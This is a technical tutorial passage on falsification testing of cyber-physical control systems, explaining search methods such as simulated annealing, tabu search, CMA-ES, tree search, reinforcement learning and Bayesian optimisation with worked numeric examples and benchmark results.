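The four-step system from the first section is small enough that we can follow every run. At each step, x moves halfway towards the input and must stay at or below 0.9. Let each input be 0, 0.5 or 1. The search starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and changes one input by 0.5 at a time. Each row of the table shows the current four inputs, their margin, and the margin after each possible change.

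| Current input | Margin | u(0) down | u(0) up | u(1) down | u(1) up | u(2) up | u(3) up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.4625 | 0.525 |
| 0.5, 1, 0, 0 | 0.275 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.525 | – | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.275 | – | 0.4 | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The search first raises u(1), then u(0), and then stops at (1, 1, 0, 0). None of this input's neighbours has a margin below 0.15, although (1, 1, 1, 1) has a margin of -0.0375. The search has reached a local minimum, an input that is at least as good as all its neighbours but not the best overall.

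A climb can stall on this system, even though raising any input always raises the later outputs, because the score depends only on the peak output. With the input (1, 1, 0, 0), x peaks at 0.75 after two steps. Raising u(2) to 0.5 lifts the next output from 0.375 to 0.625, but the peak is still 0.75, so the margin does not change. Smaller steps would also leave the peak unchanged.

The standard remedy is to restart from a random input. If the new start is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the best changes are to raise u(3), then u(2), then u(1). This is the path in the first section's table, which ends in a counterexample.

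Restarts use up the available runs quickly. With ten numbers, each round of neighbours can take 20 runs, so the competition's limit of 1,500 runs allows about 75 steps. A tester can use them on one long climb, which refines a promising input, or on 15 climbs of five steps each, which explore more of the space. Deshmukh and colleagues advise longer climbs where the score changes smoothly and shorter ones where it jumps or has narrow valleys. Testers rarely know which kind of score a system has, so most algorithms try to do some of both.

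### Accepting a worse input

Simulated annealing also keeps one input and changes it a little at a time, but it sometimes accepts a change for the worse. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out the usual version. The search starts from a random input and perturbs it. If the new margin is lower, the search moves there. If it is higher, the search still moves there with probability

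exp(−increase / temperature)

where the increase is the rise in the margin. The temperature falls as the search goes on, so bad moves become rarer. After a set number of steps the search restarts from a new random input, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the search is at (1, 1, 0, 0), with a margin of 0.15, and proposes to lower u(0) to 0.5. The margin would rise by 0.125 to 0.275. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of accepting this move is exp(−1.25), or about 0.29. The search draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the worse input if the number is below this probability. Otherwise it stays where it is. If the temperature drops by 5% after every run, it is about 0.0077 after 50 runs, and the chance of accepting the same move is then about one in 11 million.

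When a change leaves the margin the same, the formula gives an acceptance probability of 1, so annealing can also move between inputs with equal margins. Here that is enough to get past the input where the hill climb stopped. Raising u(2) to 0.5 keeps the margin at 0.15, and raising it again to 1 lowers the margin to 0.025. Raising u(3) to 0.5 leaves the margin unchanged, and raising it to 1 gives -0.0375, a counterexample. The hill climb could not take this path because the first step did not improve the margin.

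The temperature has to suit the units of the margin. A temperature of 0.1 works for a system whose margins are all below 1. On AT1, where margins can exceed 100, the same temperature would accept a move that raised the margin by 5 with probability exp(−50), which is effectively zero. Annealing would then behave like a hill climb from the start. If the temperature is far too high, the search accepts nearly every move and becomes a random walk.

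### Remembering where the search has been

The hill climb in the table tried 16 inputs, but three of them were repeats, which waste a lot of time when one run takes minutes. Tabu search avoids repeats by keeping a list of the inputs it has tried. This is easy on a grid because two inputs are either identical or clearly different. In its standard form, tabu search moves to the best neighbour that is not on the list, even if that neighbour is no better than the current input. This stops the search from returning to the minimum it has just left.

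Deshmukh and colleagues combine the list with two techniques already described. Their tool samples a limited number of neighbours and moves to the one with the lowest margin, but with a small probability it takes a worse one. When progress stops or slows greatly, it restarts from a random point. They prove that if the system has a violation that survives small changes to the input, the chance of finding it approaches 1 as the limits on climbs, restarts and refinements grow. The proof gives no estimate of how many runs that takes, so it is little help in judging a search with a fixed number of runs.

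One of the test systems has nine inputs. Its output can become unsafe only in one operating mode, which requires four inputs to be above 90 and four others to be below 10, on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen input values have a one in 100 million chance of selecting that mode. S-TaLiRo, using simulated annealing, did not find the fault in 3,000 runs. Tabu search found it after 2,058 runs on an evenly spaced grid, and after 233 runs on a grid that allowed only 0, 10, 90 and 100 for those eight inputs.

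The second grid helps because it contains the thresholds themselves. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that designers know the representative operating values of their own systems and can easily supply them. That is reasonable for an engineer at work, but the result on the even grid is more informative as a test of the algorithm. It also shows the method's main weakness, which is that if the unsafe inputs fall between the grid points, tabu search cannot find them until it refines the grid.

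### Moving a group of points

Nelder-Mead, long the default method in the toolbox Breach, keeps n + 1 inputs at once when each input is encoded as n numbers, which means 11 inputs for the ten-number encoding of AT1. In each round it reflects the worst input through the centre of the others, on the assumption that the opposite side is likely to be better. If the new input is very good, it tries going further in the same direction, and if the new input is poor, it tries a shorter move. When nothing works, it pulls all the other inputs towards the best one, which takes n runs.

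The four-step system gives a quick example if the first two inputs stay at 0.5 and the search varies only u(2) and u(3). It then needs three starting inputs:

- (0.5, 0.5), with a margin of 0.43125
- (1, 0.5), with a margin of 0.2125
- (0.5, 1), with a margin of 0.18125

The first point, (0.5, 0.5), is the worst. Reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two, (0.75, 0.75), gives (1, 1), which has a margin of 0.05625. That one run found the best values for both inputs.

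Nelder-Mead works well when the score slopes steadily in one direction. It has no built-in way to escape a local minimum, and it slows down as the number of dimensions grows. Ramezani and colleagues gave each search a good starting point by choosing the best of 100 random inputs. With 20 values for each pedal, the search still never found an input that violated AT6a, AT6b or AT6c.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a probability distribution instead of a set of points. The distribution is a bell curve in many dimensions, with a centre, an overall width, and a shape that can be longer in some directions than in others. Each round has four steps:

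1. Draw a batch of inputs from the distribution and run them all.
2. Rank them by margin and move the centre to a weighted average of the better half.
3. Stretch the distribution along the directions in which the better inputs lay.
4. Widen it if recent moves of the centre point the same way, and narrow it if they cancel out.

In the four-step system, u(3) affects the final output eight times as much as u(0). The best inputs in a batch therefore tend to have a high u(3), so the centre's u(3) value rises fastest and the distribution stretches in that direction. The distribution's width determines how much the search samples the whole space rather than refining a single region.

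Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, multiplying every margin by 1,000 would not change the search, and the tester does not have to set a temperature. The scale problem inside a requirement remains, because it arises before the ranking. On a plateau, all the inputs in a batch tie and the centre of the distribution drifts at random. The distribution can also narrow around a local minimum, after which it rarely samples anything else. A common remedy is to restart with a larger batch.

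When an input is encoded as ten numbers, the usual batch size is ten, so 1,500 runs allow 150 rounds. ForeSee uses only CMA-ES because CMA-ES did better than the other optimisers its developers tried. Zhang and colleagues also used CMA-ES in their experiments with input rules.

### Why extreme values do well

Many searches succeed at the corners of the input space, where every number is at the top or bottom of its range. The four-step system has 16 corners, and one of them, (1, 1, 1, 1), violates the limit. Trying the corners one by one finds it in at most 16 runs, while uniform random testing needs about 12,000 on average.

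Trying extreme input values helps partly because many safety limits cap a peak, and a system usually peaks when its inputs drive it as hard as possible. Extreme values also fall on the far side of any threshold that switches a system into another mode. In the nine-input system of Deshmukh and colleagues, a random set of input values has a one in 100 million chance of selecting the dangerous mode. If the eight inputs that select the mode can only be 0 or 100, the chance rises to one in 256.

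Ramezani and colleagues describe an accidental demonstration of this. An earlier comparison included SNOBFIT, a search method that fits surrogates (models of the score that take little compute). SNOBFIT received a constant score that carried no information about how close a run came to the limit. It drifted towards the extremes of the input ranges, and did as well as or better than Nelder-Mead did with a proper score.

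They therefore propose a very simple baseline that alternates between a corner it has not yet tried and a random input, and uses the margin only to check for a violation. This baseline beat Nelder-Mead over all their benchmarks. It broke one requirement on the distance between cars driving in a line on its first run. A more elaborate method is useful on a given system only if it beats this baseline there.

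The number of corners doubles with each number added to the input, from 1,024 for ten numbers to about a trillion for 40, so a search over many numbers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Corners also miss some faults that need moderate values, such as violations of AT6a, AT6b and AT6c. Full throttle takes the engine past 3,000 revolutions, and the speed cap then no longer applies. ATheNA's hand-written score for these requirements targets an average throttle of 45%.

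Ramezani and colleagues' line search combines extreme values with local refinement. It starts in the middle of the input space and draws a line through that point in a random direction. When one of the numbers reaches the end of its range, it stays there while the others continue, so a line can reach a corner. In the four-step system, the direction (4, 2, 1, 1) from the middle takes u(0) to 1 first, then u(1), then the last two together, and ends at the counterexample (1, 1, 1, 1).

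The search tests the two ends of the line and the point in the middle. If an end has the lowest margin, the search next tries the point halfway between that end and the middle. If the middle has the lowest margin, it tries the point halfway along the longer side. After three tries in a row without improvement, it draws a new line through the best input found. If the old line produced nothing better than the input it started from, the search instead continues from the second-best input on that line, which keeps it from returning to the same local minimum.

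Ramezani and colleagues gave each method 20 searches per requirement, each of up to 1,000 runs. The line search broke more requirements than any other method. On the transmission model with step-shaped inputs, it succeeded in all 20 searches on every requirement except AT1, including the three AT6 requirements on which Nelder-Mead always failed. On the hardest requirement for the line of cars, it succeeded in 10% of searches, while Nelder-Mead and SNOBFIT never succeeded.

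They also compared two ways of computing the score and concluded that the choice of search method appears to matter more. They attribute this to falsification being only partly an optimisation problem. A search can lower the margin efficiently and still fail because it never tries the extremes or never leaves the region where it started.

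## Building the input step by step during a run

The searches described so far fix the whole input before the run starts. A search can instead run the system for a few seconds, look at the state it has reached, and then choose the next stretch of input. This helps most when a violation needs several events in the right order.

*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) tests a simulated car against the requirement that its speed either stays below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stays above 65 from second 29 to second 30. To violate this, the car has to reach 100 and then slow to 65 or less by second 30. Suppose one run reaches 100 after 20 seconds but brakes too late. If the search changes the whole input, it may easily spoil the acceleration while it tries to fix the braking. A step-by-step search can save the car's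 state at 20 seconds and try several ways of braking from there.

### What the simulator has to allow

The simulator must be able to pause after each stretch and report the state. To try a second continuation, it must also be able to return to an earlier state. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, assume that the tester can observe the full state and reset every part of it. That is reasonable in simulation, but they note that it is often difficult or impossible on a physical system. It can also be hard in simulation if the model has a time delay, because the state then includes the signal over the whole delay, which no finite list of numbers describes.

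Corso and colleagues point out that if the simulator cannot restore a state, the search can restart the run and replay the inputs that led to that state. This works only if the same inputs always produce the same run, and it is slow. Extending a run 50 times, with a replay before each extension, means simulating 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 segments instead of 50.

### Growing a tree of reached states

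Rapidly exploring random trees come from robotics, where engineers use them to plan paths around obstacles. In falsification, each node of the tree is a state that the system has reached, and each branch is an input held for a short time. Dreossi and colleagues' tool, Rrt-Rex, repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random goal state, usually in a part of the state space that the tree has covered poorly.
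2. Find several states in the tree that are close to the goal, and take the one with the lowest margin.
3. Choose an input that should move the system towards the goal, and simulate a short stretch from that state.
4. Add the new state to the tree and estimate the margin of the run that led to it.

The goal only sets a direction, and the system may be unable to reach it. To judge coverage, the tool compares each region's share of the states with its share of the volume. If a region takes up a quarter of the space but holds 80% of the states, the search should move to other regions. Without this correction, using the margin to guide the search could keep returning it to a local minimum.

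Dreossi and colleagues built an artificial system to show the method's advantage. Its output starts at 0, and each second it rises by 1 if the input is positive and falls by 1 if the input is negative. The output must stay below 150 for 500 seconds. The probability that a random input violates this limit is well under one in ten billion, because the input needs far more positive values than negative ones. Rrt-Rex can keep a state where the output has reached 40 and continue from there. It found a violation after an average of 2,014 one-second steps, about as much simulated time as four full runs. S-TaLiRo, which chose whole inputs, failed in all ten searches of 5,000 runs each. Rrt-Rex still took about 38 minutes, partly because Simulink recompiles the model before every step.

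The results on more realistic models were mixed. In a model of an engine's fuel control, Rrt-Rex found inputs that broke two limits on the air-to-fuel ratio, after about 185 and 291 steps, while S-TaLiRo found none for either limit. A third requirement limited the average error at exactly 50 seconds. S-TaLiRo broke it after ten runs, but Rrt-Rex never did, because it had no useful score early in a run.

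Neither tool succeeded on a nine-input model like the one Deshmukh and colleagues tested, where eight inputs must have the right values at once to select the dangerous mode. No sequence leads up to that mode, so there is no partial progress to save.

On a diesel-engine model with more than 3,000 blocks, which tool was faster depended on the difficulty of the requirement. With the easiest limit, Rrt-Rex needed 14 seconds and S-TaLiRo 35, because Rrt-Rex could stop the 50-second run as soon as the signal crossed the limit. With two higher limits, S-TaLiRo was two to three times as fast, because its optimiser could follow the margin straight to a violation, while random exploration only slowed Rrt-Rex down.

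Other versions change how the tree grows. Corso and colleagues describe Las Vegas tree search, which first tries long stretches at extreme values, then shorter stretches and more moderate values if those don't cause a failure. Another version starts from a failure state and grows the tree backwards. It did better than the ordinary method at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control, but it needs a simulator that can start from any state the tester chooses.

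### Scoring an unfinished run

A tree search has to compare runs before they end, when the final margin may not yet be known. For example, AT1 limits a car's speed to 120 over 20 seconds. If the car's top speed in the first 10 seconds is 90, the final margin can be at most 30 but could be far lower. Dreossi and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the final margin for any requirement. If the upper bound is negative, the run has already violated the requirement. If the lower bound is positive, no continuation can violate it, so the search can abandon that branch.

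The bounds are often infinite and can't guide the search, so Rrt-Rex also computes a provisional margin by assuming that every signal keeps its latest value until the end of the run. It uses this provisional margin only to choose where to grow the tree, not to declare a violation.

The guess can mislead the search when a violation needs two opposite events. The earlier requirement was that the car stay below 100 or end above 65. Suppose two cars are at second 15, each at its highest speed so far. If a car at 80 holds its speed, its margins are 20 and 15, and the "or" takes the larger, 20. A car at 105 has already completed the first half of the violation, but its margins are -5 and 40, so its score is 40. The search would prefer the car at 80 because its score is lower.

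### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, known from programs that play Go, divides its effort between branches that look promising and branches it has hardly tried. Zhang and colleagues apply it to a car's input, which they split into five stretches. In each stretch, they divide the throttle range into three parts and the brake range into five, so each node has up to 15 branches and the tree has about 760,000 possible paths from the start to the end of the input.

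The search walks down the tree until it reaches a node with an untried branch, and adds that branch. It then runs an optimiser such as CMA-ES for a few seconds. The optimiser must keep the earlier stretches of the input within the ranges set along the path, but can vary the later ones freely. The lowest margin it finds becomes the new branch's score, and every node above it takes the lowest score among its own branches.

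Where all the branches already exist, the search follows the one with the highest value of

(1 − R/R_max) + c × √(2 ln N / n)

Here R is the lowest margin found under the branch, R_max is the largest score in the tree, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the search has followed the branch. The first term is high for branches with low margins, and the second is high for branches with few visits. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

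Suppose the search is on its 20th visit to a node with two branches, and R_max is 50. It has followed the first branch 14 times, with a lowest margin of 10, and the second branch three times, with a lowest margin of 25. The other two earlier visits created the branches. With c = 0.2, the branches' values are 0.93 and 0.78, so the search follows the first branch again. With c = 1, the values are 1.45 and 1.91, so it follows the second.

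The search adds at most 40 nodes, then makes one longer climb within the most promising sequence of ranges. For CMA-ES, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 seconds per node and 300 seconds for the last climb. The total limit was 900 seconds, the same as for CMA-ES on its own. The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten.

| Violation sought | Random testing | CMA-ES alone | CMA-ES with tree search |
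|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches 100, then slows to 65 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Engine speed passes 4,770, then drops below 600 within a second | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Car stays between 53 and 57 from second 10 to second 30 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Air-fuel ratio is off by more than 1% for four seconds | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The tree helped most on the first two, which both need a sequence of events. On the third, it only slowed the search, raising the average time from 194 seconds to 697. Random testing did best on the last one, and the tree closed only part of the gap between it and the optimiser.

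The method also has many settings: the number of stretches and ranges, the constant c, and the time for each climb. Zhang and colleagues chose separate settings for each combination of tree search and optimiser, because settings that worked for one could fail for another. They kept each combination's settings fixed across requirements, which makes the comparison fairer. A tester with an unfamiliar system would still have to find good values.

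When every node has 15 possible branches, trying each one once uses up much of the budget. A variant called progressive widening adds a branch only when the node has fewer than 0.7 × N^0.85 branches, where N is the number of visits to that node. After ten visits a node has about five branches, and the visits that didn't add a branch went to existing ones.

Although the tree is organised by time, the optimiser simulates complete inputs, so this method does not need to pause or reset the simulator. The same is true of ForeSee, which applies Monte Carlo tree search to the requirement instead of the input. Each branch at an "and" or "or" selects the part whose margin ForeSee will measure, and each path ends at a single simple condition. For the requirement that the car stay below 100 or end above 65, one branch measures the early speed and the other the final speed. ForeSee then runs CMA-ES on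 the resulting score and uses the outcome to decide which part to try next. According to Khandait and colleagues, it sets c to 0.2 and allows ten rounds of CMA-ES per attempt. At ten inputs a round, evaluating one choice can take up to 100 runs.

### Training a policy to break the system

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that takes the current state and returns the next input. At each step, the simulator runs with that input, and a reward measures progress towards a violation. Over many runs, training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

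Corso and colleagues list several advantages of reinforcement learning over tree search. The simulator only has to restart and step forward, and the method can handle random events in the environment. The policy does not have to grow with the length of the run, whereas a tree can become too large to manage. The method suits driving, where the right manoeuvre depends on how the other cars have just reacted. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, by Chang, Vargas and colleagues, applies it to manoeuvres that cause other vehicles to crash.

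The reward is hard to design because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards over the run, while the margin of an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment. Suppose one car has margins of 20, 20 and 20 at three moments, and another has −1, 100 and 100. Only the second car violates the limit, but training a policy to minimise the sum of the margins would favour the first, whose sum is 60 rather than 199. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to minimise the sum of −exp(−margin) instead. That sum is almost zero for the first car and about −2.7 for the second, so training favours the violation.

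The simplest way to make the reward reflect the worst moment of a run is to give the whole margin as a single reward at the end. But then the policy doesn't learn which of its choices helped. In the competition's transmission model with step-shaped inputs, a run involves about seven choices. If it ends with a margin of 5, the car may have braked at the wrong moment once or used too little throttle throughout. The policy needs many runs to learn the difference, and this delayed-reward problem gets worse as runs get longer.

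### Looking for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures that are likely to happen, using Monte Carlo tree search or reinforcement learning. It needs a probability model of the disturbances, such as wind gusts or a pilot's reactions. In tests of aircraft collision avoidance, the failure is often a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

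At each step, the search receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. It also receives a fixed penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the total for a failing run measures how likely the whole sequence was, provided that the model conditions each step's probability on what came before.

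Suppose one collision needs one disturbance with probability 0.001 and nine with probability 0.5 each, while another needs ten with probability 0.2 each. Their log probabilities sum to -13.1 and -16.1, so the search ranks the first higher. It is about 19 times as likely, despite its one very rare disturbance. If the most likely safe run consists of ten disturbances with probability 0.5 each, its total is -6.9 before the penalty for avoiding a collision. That penalty must exceed about 6.2, or the safe run will score higher than both collisions.

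This reward doesn't measure how close a safe run came to a collision, so testers often add a term for the smallest distance between the two aircraft.

Some versions do not need the simulator's state. In one by Ritchie Lee and colleagues, the tree search picks a random seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the next disturbance from the probability model. The list of seeds used so far represents the state. Mark Koren and Mykel Kochenderfer instead use a neural network with memory, which receives the starting conditions and its previous disturbance. Both versions make it easier to test large simulators whose internal state is hard to extract.

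### CRLFal: rewarding the moments that matter

CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool entered in the 2026 falsification competition, addresses the delayed-reward problem by scoring each stretch of the run as it happens. Khandait and colleagues describe its two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor, which is the policy, receives the system's current output and returns the next input. The critic receives both the output and the input and estimates how much reward will follow.

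The actor has three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units. In the critic, the output and the input first pass through separate layers of 128 units, and the combined result goes through layers of 256 and 128 units to give a single number.

CRLFal trains its actor and critic with a standard method, deep deterministic policy gradient. After each stretch, it stores what the system did and what reward followed. It then trains on random batches of 64 stored stretches, so it can learn from the same stretch many times. The critic learns to predict the reward for a stretch plus 0.99 times its own estimate for the next one. The actor learns to choose inputs that get higher estimates from the critic. Because each estimate builds on the next one, a later reward gradually raises the estimates for the earlier choices that led to it.

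The reward comes from a causation monitor, a program that measures how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. Suppose the speed limit is 120 and the car's speed after four stretches is 60, 110, 90 and 115. The smallest distance to the limit so far is 60, 10, 10 and 5. It stays at 10 when the car slows from 110 to 90, so a reward based on it would not show that braking was a mistake. The current distance to the limit is 60, 10, 30 and 5, which shows the setback immediately. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses causation for the opposite purpose, to train controllers that meet their requirements.

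Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may need many simulations and that its training can be complex and brittle. In the competition, however, CRLFal violated AT1 in all ten searches with a budget of 100 runs, although the rules allowed 1,500. Each run involves about seven choices, so the networks have at most about 700 stretches to learn from, while the actor alone has about 42,000 adjustable weights. The actor is unlikely to learn a general strategy for driving the car past its limits from so little data, but falsification doesn't require one, because the search ends with the first counterexample. A tester who wants to violate a different requirement has to train again, since the reward depends on the requirement.

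## Learning from past tests where to test next

Most of the searches described so far choose the next input from a few recent scores and ignore the older ones. When runs are slow, it is better to use all the scores. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, tested a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day in orbit. At that speed, the competition's limit of 1,500 runs would take almost three months. An hour of calculation between runs is worthwhile if it saves even one of these runs, but not on the transmission model, where a run takes a few seconds at most.

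Testers usually use past runs to fit a surrogate, a model fast enough for the search to query thousands of times between runs of the real system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) distinguishes surrogates of the margin, which predict the margin directly from an input, from surrogates of the system, which predict the output trace from which the tester computes the margin. A single number is easier to predict than a whole trace, but the tester then needs a new surrogate for each requirement, while a surrogate of the system can serve every requirement on the outputs it predicts.

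### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate of the margin that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It works as follows:

1. Run the system on some random inputs. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, use twice as many as there are numbers in the encoding, which would be 20 for AT1.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the margins so far.
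3. Use it to compute a predicted margin and an uncertainty for inputs that the search has not tried.
4. Combine the two in an acquisition rule, and pick the input that the rule rates best.
5. Run the real system on that input. If the margin is negative, stop. Otherwise add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

A Gaussian process treats the margins of all possible inputs as random quantities that follow a joint bell curve. Inputs that lie close together have strongly correlated margins, and the correlation fades with distance. With only one past run, the calculation is short. Suppose that margins have an average of m and a standard deviation of s before any run, that the past run scored y, and that r is the correlation between its margin and the new input's. Then

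predicted margin = m + r(y − m)

standard deviation = s × √(1 − r²)

Let m be 30, s be 20 and the past run's margin be 10. The candidates for the next test are input A, which is close to the past run, and input B, which is far from it.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the past run | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Predicted margin | 12 | 26 |
| Standard deviation | 8.7 | 19.6 |

With more runs the principle is the same, but the calculation uses the correlations between all pairs of inputs.

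A common acquisition rule, the lower confidence bound, picks the input with the lowest value of

predicted margin − β × standard deviation

The search runs the test with the lower value. With β = 1, that is A, at 3.3 against 6.4 for B. With β = 2, it is B, at -13.2 against -5.4 for A. Raising β makes the search favor unexplored regions over those near its best results. The formula that Ramezani and colleagues use raises β slowly, from about 0.7 after 20 runs to just under 1 after 1,000, so the search would choose A throughout that range.

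Another rule picks the input most likely to score below a target, usually the lowest margin so far, which here is 10. A has a 41% chance of scoring below 10, and B has a 21% chance. But falsification requires a negative margin, so a drop from 10 to 9 isn't enough. Ramezani and colleagues therefore set the target to 0 or -1. With a target of 0, A's chance is 8.4% and B's is 9.2%, so the rule picks B instead. B's margin will probably be higher than A's, but its greater uncertainty gives it a slightly better chance of being negative.

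### Many dimensions and sudden jumps

The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting 1,500 runs takes over 3,000 times as long as fitting 100. This matters most for long encodings, which usually need more runs. Ramezani and colleagues consider one standard version suitable for encodings of up to about ten numbers. With many more, almost every untried input is far from all the past runs, so the uncertainty term dominates and the search spends too much time at the edges of the input space. That can help when a violation needs extreme values, but not when it needs moderate ones, as violations of AT6a, AT6b and AT6c do.

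Jumps in the margin also cause problems, because a Gaussian process normally assumes that similar inputs have similar margins. The margin can jump if a slightly different throttle setting makes the car change gear. The fitted surface may smooth over the jump and be wrong on both sides of it. Alternatively, the fit may imply that the margin changes quickly everywhere, which makes past runs a poor guide to new ones. On a plateau, the predictions are nearly the same for every input.

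One remedy is to model only a small part of the space at a time, so that a jump in the output elsewhere doesn't distort the predictions there. The TuRBO method fits its Gaussian process inside a box centred on the best input so far. It doubles the sides of the box after a series of improvements and halves them after a series of failures. When the box becomes too small, TuRBO discards it and starts a new one.

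Another method, πBO, lets the tester state where violations are likely. It multiplies the acquisition value by

(prior weight of the input)^(c/j)

where j counts the choices made so far and c expresses the tester's confidence. Ramezani and colleagues divided each number's range into quarters and gave the outer two four times the weight of the inner two, because violations often lie at the extremes. With c = 10, an outer value still has four times the weight at the tenth choice, but only 1.15 times at the hundredth. A wrong guess therefore costs some runs but does not mislead the search for long. In their tests, the local models brought large improvements on hard benchmarks, while the prior helped most when the simulation budget was small.

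The toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo uses a version called ConBO-LS, which works on all of a model's requirements at once. One run of the simulated car yields a margin for each of its ten requirements, so a run aimed at the speed limit may also come close to breaking a rule about gears. ConBO-LS starts with 100 sampled inputs, drops each requirement once it has broken it, and continues with the rest. Khandait and colleagues note that it has 1,500 runs for all the requirements of a model together, while other tools may use 1,500 for each. (Part-X, also in Ψ-TaLiRo, uses Gaussian processes to map the unsafe part of the input space.)

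### Cheap and expensive simulators together

Engineers often have a fast, crude simulator as well as a slow, accurate one. Multi-fidelity search uses both. In the version that Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, introduced, the two margins for the same input are linked by

accurate margin = η × crude margin + gap

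The constant η measures how closely the two margins move together, and the gap is a separate Gaussian process that depends on the input. Every crude run therefore also improves the predictions for the accurate simulator, unless η is zero.

The search chooses an input and a simulator together. For each pair, it estimates how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about which input gives the lowest margin in the accurate simulator, then divides this by the run's computing time. Suppose an accurate run would reduce the uncertainty by 1 unit, and a crude run would reduce it by 0.2 and take one unit of time. If the accurate run takes 4.5 times as long, it reduces the uncertainty by 0.22 per unit of time, slightly more than the crude run. If it takes 21 times as long, the figure is only 0.05, and the search chooses the crude run.

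These are roughly the cost ratios that Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) later found for two of the five systems in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, where they measured the ratios instead of assuming them. The ratio of the accurate simulator's cost to the fast one's was about 4.5 for a lunar lander and 21 for a pole balanced on a cart. They multiplied the ratio of the running times by the similarity between the two simulators' outputs, so the cost ratio is lower when the outputs differ. However, they used cosine similarity, which ignores size, so two outputs would count as identical even if every value in one were twice as large as in the other.

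The savings in the 2022 experiments were modest. The cart and pole experiment assumed that a run took 5 units of effort on the accurate simulator and 1 on the crude one, and the method moved up to 20% of the accurate runs to the crude simulator. If six of 30 runs move, the total effort falls from 150 units to 126, or by 16%. The crude simulator in that case was just the accurate one with noise added to its sensors. All these test systems run quickly, so they give only indirect evidence about simulators that take hours.

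A crude simulator can also produce a violation that does not occur in the accurate one, so the tester has to repeat the run on the accurate simulator before treating the violation as a counterexample.

### Fitting a model of the system

ARIsTEO, the tool that Menghi and colleagues built for slow models such as the satellite, fits a surrogate of the system. It repeats a cycle:

1. Fit a simple model to the inputs and outputs of the real runs so far.
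2. Search this model for a violation, using S-TaLiRo as if the model were the real system.
3. Run the real system on the input that the search found.
4. If the real run violates the requirement, stop. If it does not, add it to the data and go back to step 1.

In the competition, ARIsTEO starts from a single real run. Its surrogate predicts each output value from the two previous output values and two earlier input values, with weights that it learns from the data. The four-step system from the first section has an even simpler form:

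x(t+1) = a × x(t) + b × u(t)

Suppose the tester does not know a and b, and runs the system with a constant input of 0.5. The first two outputs are 0.25 and 0.375. The first gives 0.25 = 0.5b, so b is 0.5. The second gives 0.375 = 0.25a + 0.25, so a is also 0.5. A search on the model with these values can find the input (1, 1, 1, 1) without running the real system, and a second real run confirms the violation.

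Suppose the real system also has a limiter that stops x from rising above 0.88. In the first run, x stays well below 0.88, so the surrogate is the same as before and predicts a peak of 0.9375 for (1, 1, 1, 1). The real run peaks at 0.88 and passes. The input is a false counterexample, which violates the requirement in the surrogate but not in the system. The check in step 3 catches it, using one real run.

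Refitting does not always correct the error immediately. If ARIsTEO's model had the simple form above and the tool chose a and b to fit both runs as closely as possible, the predicted peak would fall only to about 0.903, still above the limit of 0.9, so the next search would propose the same input. No choice of a and b can represent a limiter. A more flexible model could, but fitting it would require more runs.

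The check also catches only false alarms. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that an unsafe input is safe, the search does not run that input on the real system, so the violation goes undetected.

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, which searched the real models directly. On five public models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations and took 31% less time to find them. On the satellite model, the inputs were the temperatures of four components, each encoded with 16 control points, and one of the three requirements was that the satellite never point more than two degrees away from its target. ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements on two versions of the model, taking about four hours per violation. S-TaLiRo found none in four hours. But if every run took the usual 84 minutes, four hours allowed only about three runs, so almost no direct search could have succeeded.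 ARIsTEO's success shows that a simple surrogate was accurate enough to find a violation within a few real runs.

### Solving the surrogate exactly

ARIsTEO searches its surrogate by trial and error and can miss a violation that the surrogate contains. *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) presents FReaK, which avoids this by fitting a model that an exact solver can handle. The model has to be linear, meaning each new value is a weighted sum of the old values and the inputs.

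Most control systems are not linear, but some become linear if the model tracks extra quantities. Take the system

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + x(t)²

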